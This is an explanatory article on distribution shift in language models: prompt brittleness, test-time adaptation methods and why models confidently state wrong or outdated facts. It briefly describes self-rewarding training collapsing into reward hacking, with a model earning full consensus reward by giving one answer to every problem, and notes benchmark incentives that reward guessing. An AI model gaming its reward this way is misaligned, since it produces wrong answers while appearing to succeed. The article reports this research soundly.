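# Distribution shift in fixed-weight language models: how they fail and what can be done

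## Fixed weights, training data and distribution shift

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, adds one of the probable tokens to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. A token may be a whole word or part of one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way.

The numbers used in the calculation are the model's weights, or parameters. A small model has a few billion of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions. During training, an automatic procedure goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that each token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. If θ stands for all the weights, the model computes p_θ(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of the i-th token given all the tokens before it. The training objective is to minimize the average of −log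 p_θ(x) over the training texts x. Whatever the model has learned of facts, grammar and arithmetic is stored in the weights, and there is no separate table of facts that someone could look up or correct.

A fixed-weight model is one whose stored weights do not permanently change after release. Its output can still vary a great deal with the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. For example, adding a few worked examples to the prompt may improve the answers without changing the weights, which is called in-context learning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes test-time training, which turns each incoming question into a small training exercise and updates the weights before the model answers. If those updates are made to a temporary copy, the stored model remains fixed.

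The world keeps changing after a model's training data is collected. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model from before 2023 may well answer Paris Saint-Germain, the club he left that year for Inter Miami.

### Distribution shift and its classical kinds

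Let x be an input and y the correct output. Suppose that the pairs (x, y) in the training data follow a probability distribution p_train(x, y), while the pairs encountered in use follow p_test(x, y). Distribution shift means that p_train ≠ p_test. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters. Training minimises the average error on a sample, and with a large enough sample that average comes close to the average error in use, provided the sample and the data in use come from the same distribution. If they don't, the model may still do well on the new inputs, but its training score no longer gives much reason to expect it.

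The joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is how likely each output is given that input. It also factors as p(y) p(x|y). The classical kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a program trained to tell happy from unhappy customers using reviews of older products might be applied to reviews of a new product. The new reviews use different vocabulary, but any given review would still have the same correct label.

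In label shift, the distribution of labels, p(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In an epidemic, more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before. Similarly, a postal strike might raise the share of a company's customer emails that are about late parcels from one in twenty to one in two, with little change in how they are worded. Because these emails were rare in the training data, a program that sorts them by topic tends to misclassify the ambiguous ones.

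Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. The Messi question is one example. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer one, the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review.

The names for these shifts vary more than the formulas do. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what most others call concept shift, and Tamang and colleagues recognise only two kinds, covariate and semantic. The scheme was also developed for classifiers with a short, fixed list of labels, and it fits less well when the output is free text. Hupkes and colleagues point out that in language modelling a change in p(x) directly changes p(y|x), because the output is itself more text. A prompt can even turn one kind of shift into another. Adding "from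 a review of mascara" before "it doesn't run" removes the contradiction between the two meanings, leaving, at worst, an unfamiliar input.

### Several training distributions instead of one

A modern language model has at least three training distributions, one for each of the stages that *Beyond Static Models* (2026) lists, while the formula p_train ≠ p_test has only one. Pretraining uses vast collections of text and produces a model that can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. Instruction tuning (also called "supervised fine-tuning") then trains the model on a much more selective set of instructions with good responses. Finally, preference training uses human feedback to steer the model towards answers people prefer.

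An input can be common in one of these collections and almost absent from another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Tsinghua University, bases its definition of "out of distribution" on this. An input x is out of distribution with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data distribution D⁽ᵏ⁾ in some specified sense, for instance if its probability falls below a threshold τₖ, or if it lies outside the region that the stage's data appears to cover. It is out of distribution for the model as a whole if this holds for any stage that matters to the task. The paper's example is a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining covered plenty of code, but instruction tuning never covered that format, so the model fails to follow the instruction even though it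 has the knowledge it needs.

Hupkes and colleagues had already classified experiments by where the shift occurs, such as between pretraining and fine-tuning data, between pretraining and test data, or at several points at once. Wang and colleagues add preference training as a separate stage and apply the classification to individual inputs. Their definition includes the phrase "in some specified sense", which leaves much open. Rarity alone would flag nearly every prompt of a paragraph or more, including many that models handle without difficulty, because almost all such prompts are strings that nobody has typed before. To be usable, the definition needs a measure of resemblance, and the choice of measure will determine which inputs count as strange.

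There is decent evidence that the instruction stage matters separately. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tuned three pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion weights, varying only the tuning prompts. These came from WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models, which they divided by date, type of user (early or late adopter, heavy or light use) and place. They tuned one copy of a model on one slice and another on prompts that matched the test, then had GPT-4o judge which gave the better answers. Copies tuned on the wrong type of user lost 87% of the comparisons and won 2%. Those tuned on the wrong place lost 88% and won 1%, but those tuned on the wrong period lost only 44% and won 37%. The headline figure of 73% is the average of these three loss rates, not a 73% drop in answer quality.

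So broad pretraining did not make up for a mismatch in the tuning data. But a larger shift did not always do more damage. On MAUVE, a similarity score, user groups averaged 0.61 and time periods 0.54, compared with 0.96 for random samples of the same prompts. The user groups differed less by this measure, yet they produced twice the loss rate. This may be partly because the rival copy in the time comparisons was also trained on the earlier months, so it shared much of its training data with the copy it was compared against. Part of the geographic gap may also reflect a difference in language, since one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to keep only English ones.

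Seegmiller and Preum could run this test because they chose the tuning data themselves. Outsiders can rarely do the same for pretraining. Wang and colleagues call a training stage's data fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset is available, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. Pretraining data for commercial models is usually partially observable or unobservable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was 41, down 17 points in a year, and training data was still among the areas where disclosure was weak.

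Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers public and non-public datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026, though smaller open-source teams had published one. The UK's data protection regulator examined ten large developers and also concluded that they must explain more about what data they use and where it comes from, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. Even full compliance with the EU rule would make the data only partially observable,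 because developers would be publishing a summary of the data rather than a sample of it.

When nobody outside the company can inspect a model's pretraining data, researchers often infer that a question was unfamiliar to the model from the fact that it answered incorrectly, which is circular. Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that presume a shift without checking it, and they give closed training data as one reason this happens. Dates are more reliable evidence, because text collected before a match can't report its result.

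### Four failures and two kinds of remedy

Inputs can be unfamiliar to a model in different ways, and the remedy depends on which applies. Wang and colleagues argue that no adjustment of the model can fix three situations: missing knowledge, computations the model cannot perform, and several shifts at once. In a fourth, milder case, the model has the knowledge and ability it needs, but the task appears in an unfamiliar form.

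| Failure | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar form | A routine coding request arrives in an odd layout | The knowledge is in the weights, but the wording or format fails to bring it out |
| Missing knowledge | A user asks about yesterday's news | The fact is neither in the weights nor derivable from the prompt |
| Computation gap | A user wants the exact product of two twenty-digit numbers | The network cannot carry out the procedure reliably with its own weights |
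| Combined shift | A doctor asks about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients, in an unusual format | Two or more shifts affect the same question |

When the form of a question is unfamiliar, it makes sense to try adjusting the model. Test-time adaptation does this using only the incoming questions, without correct answers. It alters a temporary copy of the weights, the prompt or the input so that the model makes better use of what it has already learned. The other three failures require, at least in part, something from outside the model. Retrieval finds a relevant document and adds it to the prompt, while a tool such as a calculator or code interpreter can do the sum. If neither works, the system can abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person. Wang and colleagues base their whole case on this contrast between adjusting the model and using outside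 help. They argue that there is a "coverage ceiling" above which no feasible change to the weights helps, so a system should diagnose the shift, act on it and verify the result.

Yang and colleagues' survey classifies methods differently, grouping in-context learning, retrieval, fine-tuning and test-time training together as domain adaptation. This grouping has some merit, since worked examples and retrieved documents both reach the model through the prompt. For missing knowledge, though, the source of the information matters most, because having a program reword a prompt adds no new facts, while including this morning's newspaper adds some.

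The computation gap fits the term "distribution shift" least well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. One obstacle is that such a model receives the word as tokens, something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters. The researchers say the unusual question may have contributed, but they give more weight to the model being poorly suited to the task, because DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and arrives at 1. A model can evidently fail at a calculation even when nothing about the data is unusual. The category is still useful because calculation errors and missing facts need different remedies.

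### Why the failures are often silent

A language model produces some continuation whether or not its weights hold anything relevant, because its probabilities over the possible next tokens always add up to one. It has no built-in equivalent of the empty result or error message that a database returns when it lacks a record.

The continuation usually looks right as well. Dates, citations and dosages each have a form that recurs constantly in the training data, so the model learns the form easily, but a particular date or dose may have appeared once or never. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all in the requested format but all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

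"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces confident mistakes to the aim of pretraining. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would imitate the training text badly, because that text is full of definite statements. To imitate it well, a model has to give some probability to statements of the right type, and where no pattern separates the true ones from the false, some of its output will be false. The paper proves that the rate of false output is roughly at least twice the rate at which the same model, used as a judge, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. This bound holds even if the training data contains no errors and the questions come from the same distribution as the training data, so distribution shift is only one of several causes of confident mistakes.

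Later training teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent, but the incentives often favor guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. Preference training can also discourage models from admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

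Some warning of an error may exist inside a model even when its text gives no sign of it. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activations, and its replies to direct questions about its own certainty, help predict whether an answer is correct. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers matched how often those answers were right, but the match was worse afterwards. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a hallucinating model "offers no internal hooks" by which anyone could catch the error.

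## Familiar tasks in unfamiliar wording: adapting the model at test time

In Scotland, "messages and a piece" can mean groceries and a sandwich. *You only need 4 extra tokens* (Xu, Yao et al., 2025) uses the phrase as an example of a question that a language model misreads. Dialect, professional jargon and odd layouts can all cause the mildest of the four failures, the one due to unfamiliar form. In principle, this failure is easy to check for by asking the same question in familiar words and seeing whether the answer improves.

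### How much wording alone can cost

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) runs this check in reverse. It takes eight existing benchmarks, alters the wording of the questions without changing the correct answers, and compares the scores. Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. GPT-4o also wrote paraphrases that change the vocabulary or sentence structure. A language model judged samples of every kind, and three human annotators checked the kinds most likely to damage the meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept all the information needed to answer it.

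The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

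Each figure is for the worst disturbance in its group, so a typical disturbance lowers scores less. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, loses about 2% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU from character-level typos alone. Only the small Llama model under padding comes near the paper's headline drop of about 21%.

Bad typing did more harm than rewording. Apart from GPT-5, the models in the table lost less than one point to paraphrases. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may paraphrase into more standard English than people write, which would make the questions easier. They also didn't test dialect or professional jargon, so the Scottish shopper's problem remains unmeasured.

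They also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let D range over the questions and let P range over the wordings. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

The term Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and E_D[Var_P(Y | D)] is large when the model gets the same question right in some wordings and wrong in others. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each wording only once and so could not separate the effect of wording from randomness in the model's answers.

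A single disturbance changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Pairs of disturbances did more damage, and some cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%. Reasoning step by step helped only a little. With Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss caused by the most harmful word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Both commercial models date from 2025, so the exact numbers may not hold for their successors.

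### Making the model more confident

Test-time adaptation became popular with image classifiers. A 2021 method called Tent takes a batch of unlabelled images and computes the model's probabilities p_c for each possible label c. It then adjusts the model to lower the entropy of those probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c.

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across the labels. Tent changes only the scale and shift numbers and the running statistics in the network's normalisation layers. The adapted network then labels the images.

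Making a model more confident helps only if its confident predictions tend to be correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) connects the method to the old machine-learning principle that the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few examples. Lowering entropy pushes examples away from the boundary, which helps if most of them are already on the correct side. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that a version of Tent raised average accuracy from 38.8% to about 59% on images with fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog.

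Text is harder because an answer is a long sequence of choices. The entropy of a model's answers y to a question q is the average of −log p_θ(y | q) over all the answers it might write, which are too many to enumerate. The usual shortcut is to let the model write one answer and then lower the entropy of its next-token probabilities at each position. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* that this optimises only part of the intended objective. The exact gradient has a second term, because changing the weights also changes which answers the model is likely to write. Using both terms, they improved the speech recogniser Whisper in more than 20 settings, including noise and foreign accents. But a recording largely determines its transcript, so the method may not work as well on open-ended questions.

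Tent has done badly on language models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, used it to minimize the entropy of 80 generated tokens. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 0.245 to 0.078 on a set of geography questions, and from 0.367 to 0.004 on Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions.

### Learning from the questions

Hu and colleagues' own method, TLM, trains on the questions and ignores the model's answers. It lowers the perplexity of the prompt, which measures how poorly the model predicts the prompt's own text. For a prompt x of T tokens,

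P(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

1. Collect unlabelled questions from the new domain. Each test set had 5,000.
2. Compute the perplexity of each question. Skip any below e³, about 20, and weight the rest in proportion to their perplexity.
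3. Take gradient steps that lower the weighted perplexity, changing only some small matrices added to the model.
4. Answer the questions with the adapted copy.

The small matrices come from a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a large weight matrix W and uses W + BA in its place, where B has only a few columns and A only a few rows (eight in this case). If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536. B starts at zero, so the adapted copy is identical to the original at first.

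It isn't obvious why predicting questions better should improve the answers. Hu and colleagues argue that a small step of size η changes the log-probability of the reference answer y by approximately

η · ∇log p_θ(x) · ∇log p_θ(y | x).

This is positive whenever the change that makes the question more probable also tends to make the answer more probable. They checked 400 batches of 50 question–answer pairs, and it was non-negative in 98.75% of them, so the assumption seems to hold on their data. But the check uses the probability of the exact wording of the reference answer, which reflects its tone and layout as well as its content.

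The same problem affects the headline result, an improvement of "at least 20%" in "domain knowledge adaptation". The score is ROUGE-Lsum, which measures the longest sequences of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, relative to the lengths of both texts. For Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.245 to 0.321 on geography, from 0.083 to 0.132 on agriculture, from 0.127 to 0.237 on medicine and from 0.233 to 0.324 on finance. Some gains were below 20%, such as Llama 2 13B's rise from 0.238 to 0.276 on finance.

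A model can score higher on ROUGE by matching the style or length of the references without getting more facts right. Matching the references is also weak evidence of domain knowledge, because ChatGPT generated the medical dialogues and one "finance" question is about what to wear to a Halloween party.

Other metrics don't settle the matter. On agriculture, Llama 3 8B's ROUGE score rose while its BERTScore, which compares meanings using another neural network, fell from 0.667 to 0.653. But BERTScore also has problems. When Xu and colleagues applied an entropy method called EATA to Llama 3.2 3B, its ROUGE score on agriculture fell from 8.3 to 0.4 out of 100, yet its BERTScore rose slightly. The 20% gain is best read as a closer match in wording and style, since questions without answers supply hardly any new facts.

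The reasoning tests offer somewhat better evidence, because they require an exact match with the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 77.6% to 91.0% and Llama 3 8B's from 76.1% to 80.7%. Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B each gained only half a percentage point. Part of even the largest gain may come from formatting, since an exact-match test can reject a correct number in an unexpected form. Such a gain would still count as fixing the failure discussed here.

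The gains also depend on when the model is updated. In the main experiments, the model trained on the full set of questions before answering any. When Hu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer questions as they arrived and updated it after every 100, the gain on medicine shrank from 88% to 6% and the gain on finance from 39% to 5%, while the gain on agriculture grew. A service that must answer each customer immediately is therefore likely to gain less than the main experiments suggest, at least in some domains.

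Test-time training on related examples applies the same kind of objective to different text. Hu and colleagues describe a method by Hardt and Sun that searches a large index for the passages most similar to the prompt, trains a copy of the model to predict them, and then uses that copy to answer the prompt. Another method, SIFT, chooses passages for the information they add as well as their similarity. Both methods need a suitable collection of text and time to search it. Because they use outside text, they go beyond test-time adaptation in the strict sense and overlap with retrieval.

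### Combining the two signals

Xu and colleagues' method, SyTTA, lowers the perplexity of the question and the entropy of the first few tokens of the answer together. In its cheaper version, the original model first writes a short opening, typically four tokens long, for each answer and stores its probabilities at each position. The method then trains small LoRA matrices on a weighted sum of three quantities: the question's perplexity (in logarithmic form), the entropy over the opening, and a penalty for moving away from the original model. At each position the penalty is

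Σ_a p_θ′(a) log [p_θ′(a) / p_θ(a)],

where a ranges over the possible next tokens, p_θ is the original model and p_θ′ the adapted copy. It becomes very large if the copy starts to favour a token that the original considered nearly impossible. The weights shift during training so that neither main signal drowns out the other. After a single pass through the questions, the copy stops learning and answers them. The system returns to the original model before it moves on to another domain.

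The table shows average ROUGE-Lsum scores, multiplied by 100, on the same four subjects that Hu and colleagues used.

| Model | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | TLM | SyTTA, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 23.2 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.0 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18.2 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 |

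TLM alone achieves most of the gain over the unadapted model, especially for the Llama models, so most of the gain seems to come from lowering the question's perplexity. Tent, which uses entropy alone, ruined the Llama models but not the Qwen ones, which Xu and colleagues believe had more thorough training after pretraining. On agriculture, Tent raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 9.4 to 19.6, slightly above that of four-token SyTTA.

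Four tokens generally worked better than sixteen. The model's uncertainty peaks at the start of an answer and then drops quickly, so later tokens add mostly noise. On agriculture, four tokens raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 87% or 106%, depending on the version of the method, and the gain passed 120% only with eight or sixteen tokens. These detailed results don't match the abstract, which claims a gain of over 120% with "only 4 extra tokens".

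These experiments are also a partial replication of TLM, with mixed results. Hu and colleagues reported that TLM raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on agriculture from 9.8 to 16.5, but Xu and colleagues found a rise from 9.4 to only 11.2. On Dolly, Llama 3.2 3B improved slightly in the original paper but fell from 30.7 to 24.8 in the later one. Neither team tested its method the way *Brittlebench* tests models, by changing the wording while keeping the correct answer fixed, so we can't tell from their scores whether the models got better at understanding unfamiliar questions or at imitating a dataset's style.

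### Rewarding the majority answer

Mathematics problems usually have short final answers that a program can compare, which makes another training signal possible. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model write 64 solutions to each test problem and takes the most common final answer as a provisional label. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with that label and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the 64 solutions then makes the rewarded ones more probable, and the process repeats with new solutions from the updated model.

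The gains in mathematics were large. Qwen2.5-Math 7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the broader problem set MATH-500. Qwen3 8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, went from 26.9% to 46.7% on AIME. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, changed much less, by between −1.4 and +4.9 points across six models. One weak model, Mistral Nemo, dropped from 0.8% to zero on AIME. The method also takes a lot of compute. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but 80 rounds with 64 solutions per problem come to more than 150,000 solutions.

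He and colleagues offer the most direct theory of why this works. They prove that methods that reward a model for its own confidence, or for agreement among its answers, converge towards a sharpened version of the model's initial answer distribution. The standard training objective combines the reward with a penalty, of strength τ, for departing from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^{1/τ}. Each further round of sampling and training raises the odds again, until the model gives that answer nearly every time. A model that reaches the same answer in 60% of its attempts can therefore learn to give it almost always, whether the answer is right or wrong.

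Drawing more samples doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Let ρ be the probability that a single solution is correct, and let m be the number of solutions. If ρ is above one half, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). With m = 65, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time if ρ = 0.7, but more than 99% of the time if ρ = 0.3. The two cases look identical without outside information, because most of the solutions agree in both. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that on complex problems the correct answer often isn't the most frequent one.

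Zuo and colleagues found that trained models exceeded the accuracy of their initial majority vote. Sharpening each problem separately could only bring a model up to that level, so it can't be the whole explanation. Training on one benchmark also improved results on others. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one can change which answer wins the vote on another.

Some of the benefit may have little to do with the labels. He and colleagues found that training on small datasets could improve reasoning even with incorrect majority votes, and other researchers have improved certain models using random rewards. These results suggest that training partly brings out habits the model already had, such as showing its work or answering in the expected format.

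None of this theory establishes that larger models benefit more. Zuo and colleagues found that gains grew with model size within the Qwen2.5 family. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with SyTTA, however, the 7B Qwen model improved more than the 14B one, while the larger Llama model improved more than the smaller one.

### How adaptation collapses

A model can maximize an objective that rewards confidence without answering correctly. If it responds to every question by repeating a single word with complete certainty, its entropy is zero. If it answers 7 to every mathematics problem, its answers always match, so it receives the full majority-vote reward. Neither objective depends on the correct answer, so neither penalizes these solutions. Text generation is especially prone to this failure because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a repetition tends to continue once it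 begins. Lowering the perplexity of questions is safer in this respect because the questions are real, varied text, which a model that can only repeat itself predicts badly.

Models trained with majority-vote rewards usually improve at first and then decline. He et al. saw this with every self-rewarding method they tried, though the decline began at different times. Whether the decline occurs also depends on the number of training problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites their finding that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. This seems surprising, since more data normally makes training more stable.

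Ding explains it with a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the probability of + on some problem, and let z = log(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. If the model samples three answers and rewards the majority, the average push on z is proportional to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so the more probable answer becomes even more probable. The push shrinks as the model approaches certainty.

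Suppose that N problems share some weights. Ding writes the log-odds of problem i as z_i = u_i + λv, where u_i is specific to that problem, v is common to all of them, and λ measures how strongly v affects each one. For example, v might be a general preference for a certain number. If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, their effects on v cancel out. But if chance tips v slightly towards +, then + wins a few more votes, which pushes v further in the same direction. This feedback continues while the problems are still undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, and dies out once each has settled on its own answer.

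The outcome is therefore a race. Each problem gets only 1/N of the training signal for its own u_i, so adding problems makes each one settle more slowly, while v collects the signal from all of them. Above a critical number of problems, the common preference wins and every problem ends with the same answer. Ding estimates that number as

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, a is the model's initial confidence and F* is the strongest possible push, about 0.096. A more confident starting model can handle more problems.

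In experiments with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, which supports the mechanism. The formula is less useful as a safety limit, because predictions based on the network's initial state underestimated collapse and were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. The length of training also matters. TTRL trained on the 500 problems in MATH-500, close to the size at which others saw trouble, but made only ten passes through them.

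### Safeguards against collapse

One safeguard is to train on only some of the inputs. EATA keeps those with confident predictions, since these are more likely to be right. This didn't prevent collapse on Llama 3 8B, whose agriculture score fell from 0.083 to 0.002. TLM does roughly the opposite and keeps questions that the model predicts poorly. Its filter improved the same model's scores by 0.6% to 5.1% compared with training on every question, so filtering matters little compared with the choice of objective.

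Majority votes can be filtered by how decisive they were. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts an answer as correct only under strict conditions, and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. Haoyu Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on problems where the vote was close. Their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but they acknowledge that it can't detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how such an answer gains votes from round to round, and uses outside tools to check it.

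Updating only a few parameters limits the damage to a model's other abilities. When Hu and colleagues adapted a model to each of their four subjects and then tested it on GSM8K, it kept more of its mathematical ability with LoRA than when all its weights could change. SyTTA's penalty for departing from the original model serves a similar purpose, and it helped most when the model kept rewriting its own answer openings during training, because small errors could then build up.

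A reset undoes any damage to the model, but it can't correct answers already given. SyTTA resets between domains. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) describes SLOT, which takes a few training steps for each prompt and then discards the resulting changes, so one user's question can't affect the next user's answer. Frequent resets also remove anything useful the model could have carried over to similar questions, and they don't stop a large update from ruining the current answer.

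Developers can also watch for early signs of collapse and stop adapting the model when they appear. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, lists falling entropy (from about 0.4 to below 0.05), rewards that no longer vary and identical outputs. But confidence-based adaptation is meant to lower entropy, so developers can't tell success from collapse by falling entropy alone. Testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers would be more reliable, but it requires labels, which this kind of adaptation otherwise doesn't need.

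### Rewriting the question instead of the model

The last approach leaves the weights unchanged, so errors can't accumulate from one user to the next. The system writes k versions of the question, has the model answer each one, and returns the most common answer. This takes roughly k times as much computation and requires answers that a program can compare. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no clear rule for voting.

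*Brittlebench* provides some indirect support. Typos and spacing errors lowered models' scores by 6 to 10 points, while paraphrases by GPT-4o barely affected most models. Rewriting a badly typed prompt to remove the errors might therefore recover much of the loss. However, Romanou and colleagues paraphrased clean questions and did not test whether a paraphrase can repair a damaged one.

Other methods combine rewriting with adaptation. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues) generates rewordings of the test questions and trains the model on them, so that it doesn't overfit to one phrasing. *Model Whisper* (Kang, Shi and Chen) places "steering vectors" in front of the input. These are lists of numbers that sit where extra words would go and adjust the model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

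Voting over rewrites works best when the model makes different mistakes on different versions. The formula for majority votes assumes independent answers, but one model's rewrites are unlikely to be independent. If the model takes "messages" to mean texts when it rewrites the Scottish shopper's question, every version will contain the same mistake.

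## Facts the model never learned, and why adaptation cannot supply them

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid a few hours later. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had come across misinformation. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, more than a year before the raid, so rewording the question could not have added the event to the model's weights.

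Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, and that ChatGPT did too when Marcus tried it a couple of hours later. But *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), a report in the Spanish newspaper Levante-EMV, describes users who got denials for most of the day, even after showing ChatGPT screenshots of the news. When the Tow Center repeated *Wired*'s question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly.

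The Tow Center argues that old training data can't be the full explanation, since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Chatbots with web access decide question by question whether to search, and ChatGPT evidently did not always decide the same way. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computation on the answer. Marcus suspects that OpenAI's staff patched the error by hand, but a web search is enough to explain the correction, and it is the documented explanation for 5 January. The errors therefore occurred because the weights contained no information about the event and the system around the model failed to look it up.

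### Too new, too rare or private

The raid happened after the model's training cutoff. When a fact changes after the cutoff, the training text still contains the old version, often thousands of times, so the most likely mistake is an answer that used to be right. ChatGPT's answer that Maduro was still in office fits this pattern.

Other facts, like Adam Kalai's birthday, predate the training cutoff but appear too rarely in the training data for the model to learn them. The model has no outdated answer to give, so it tends to make something up.

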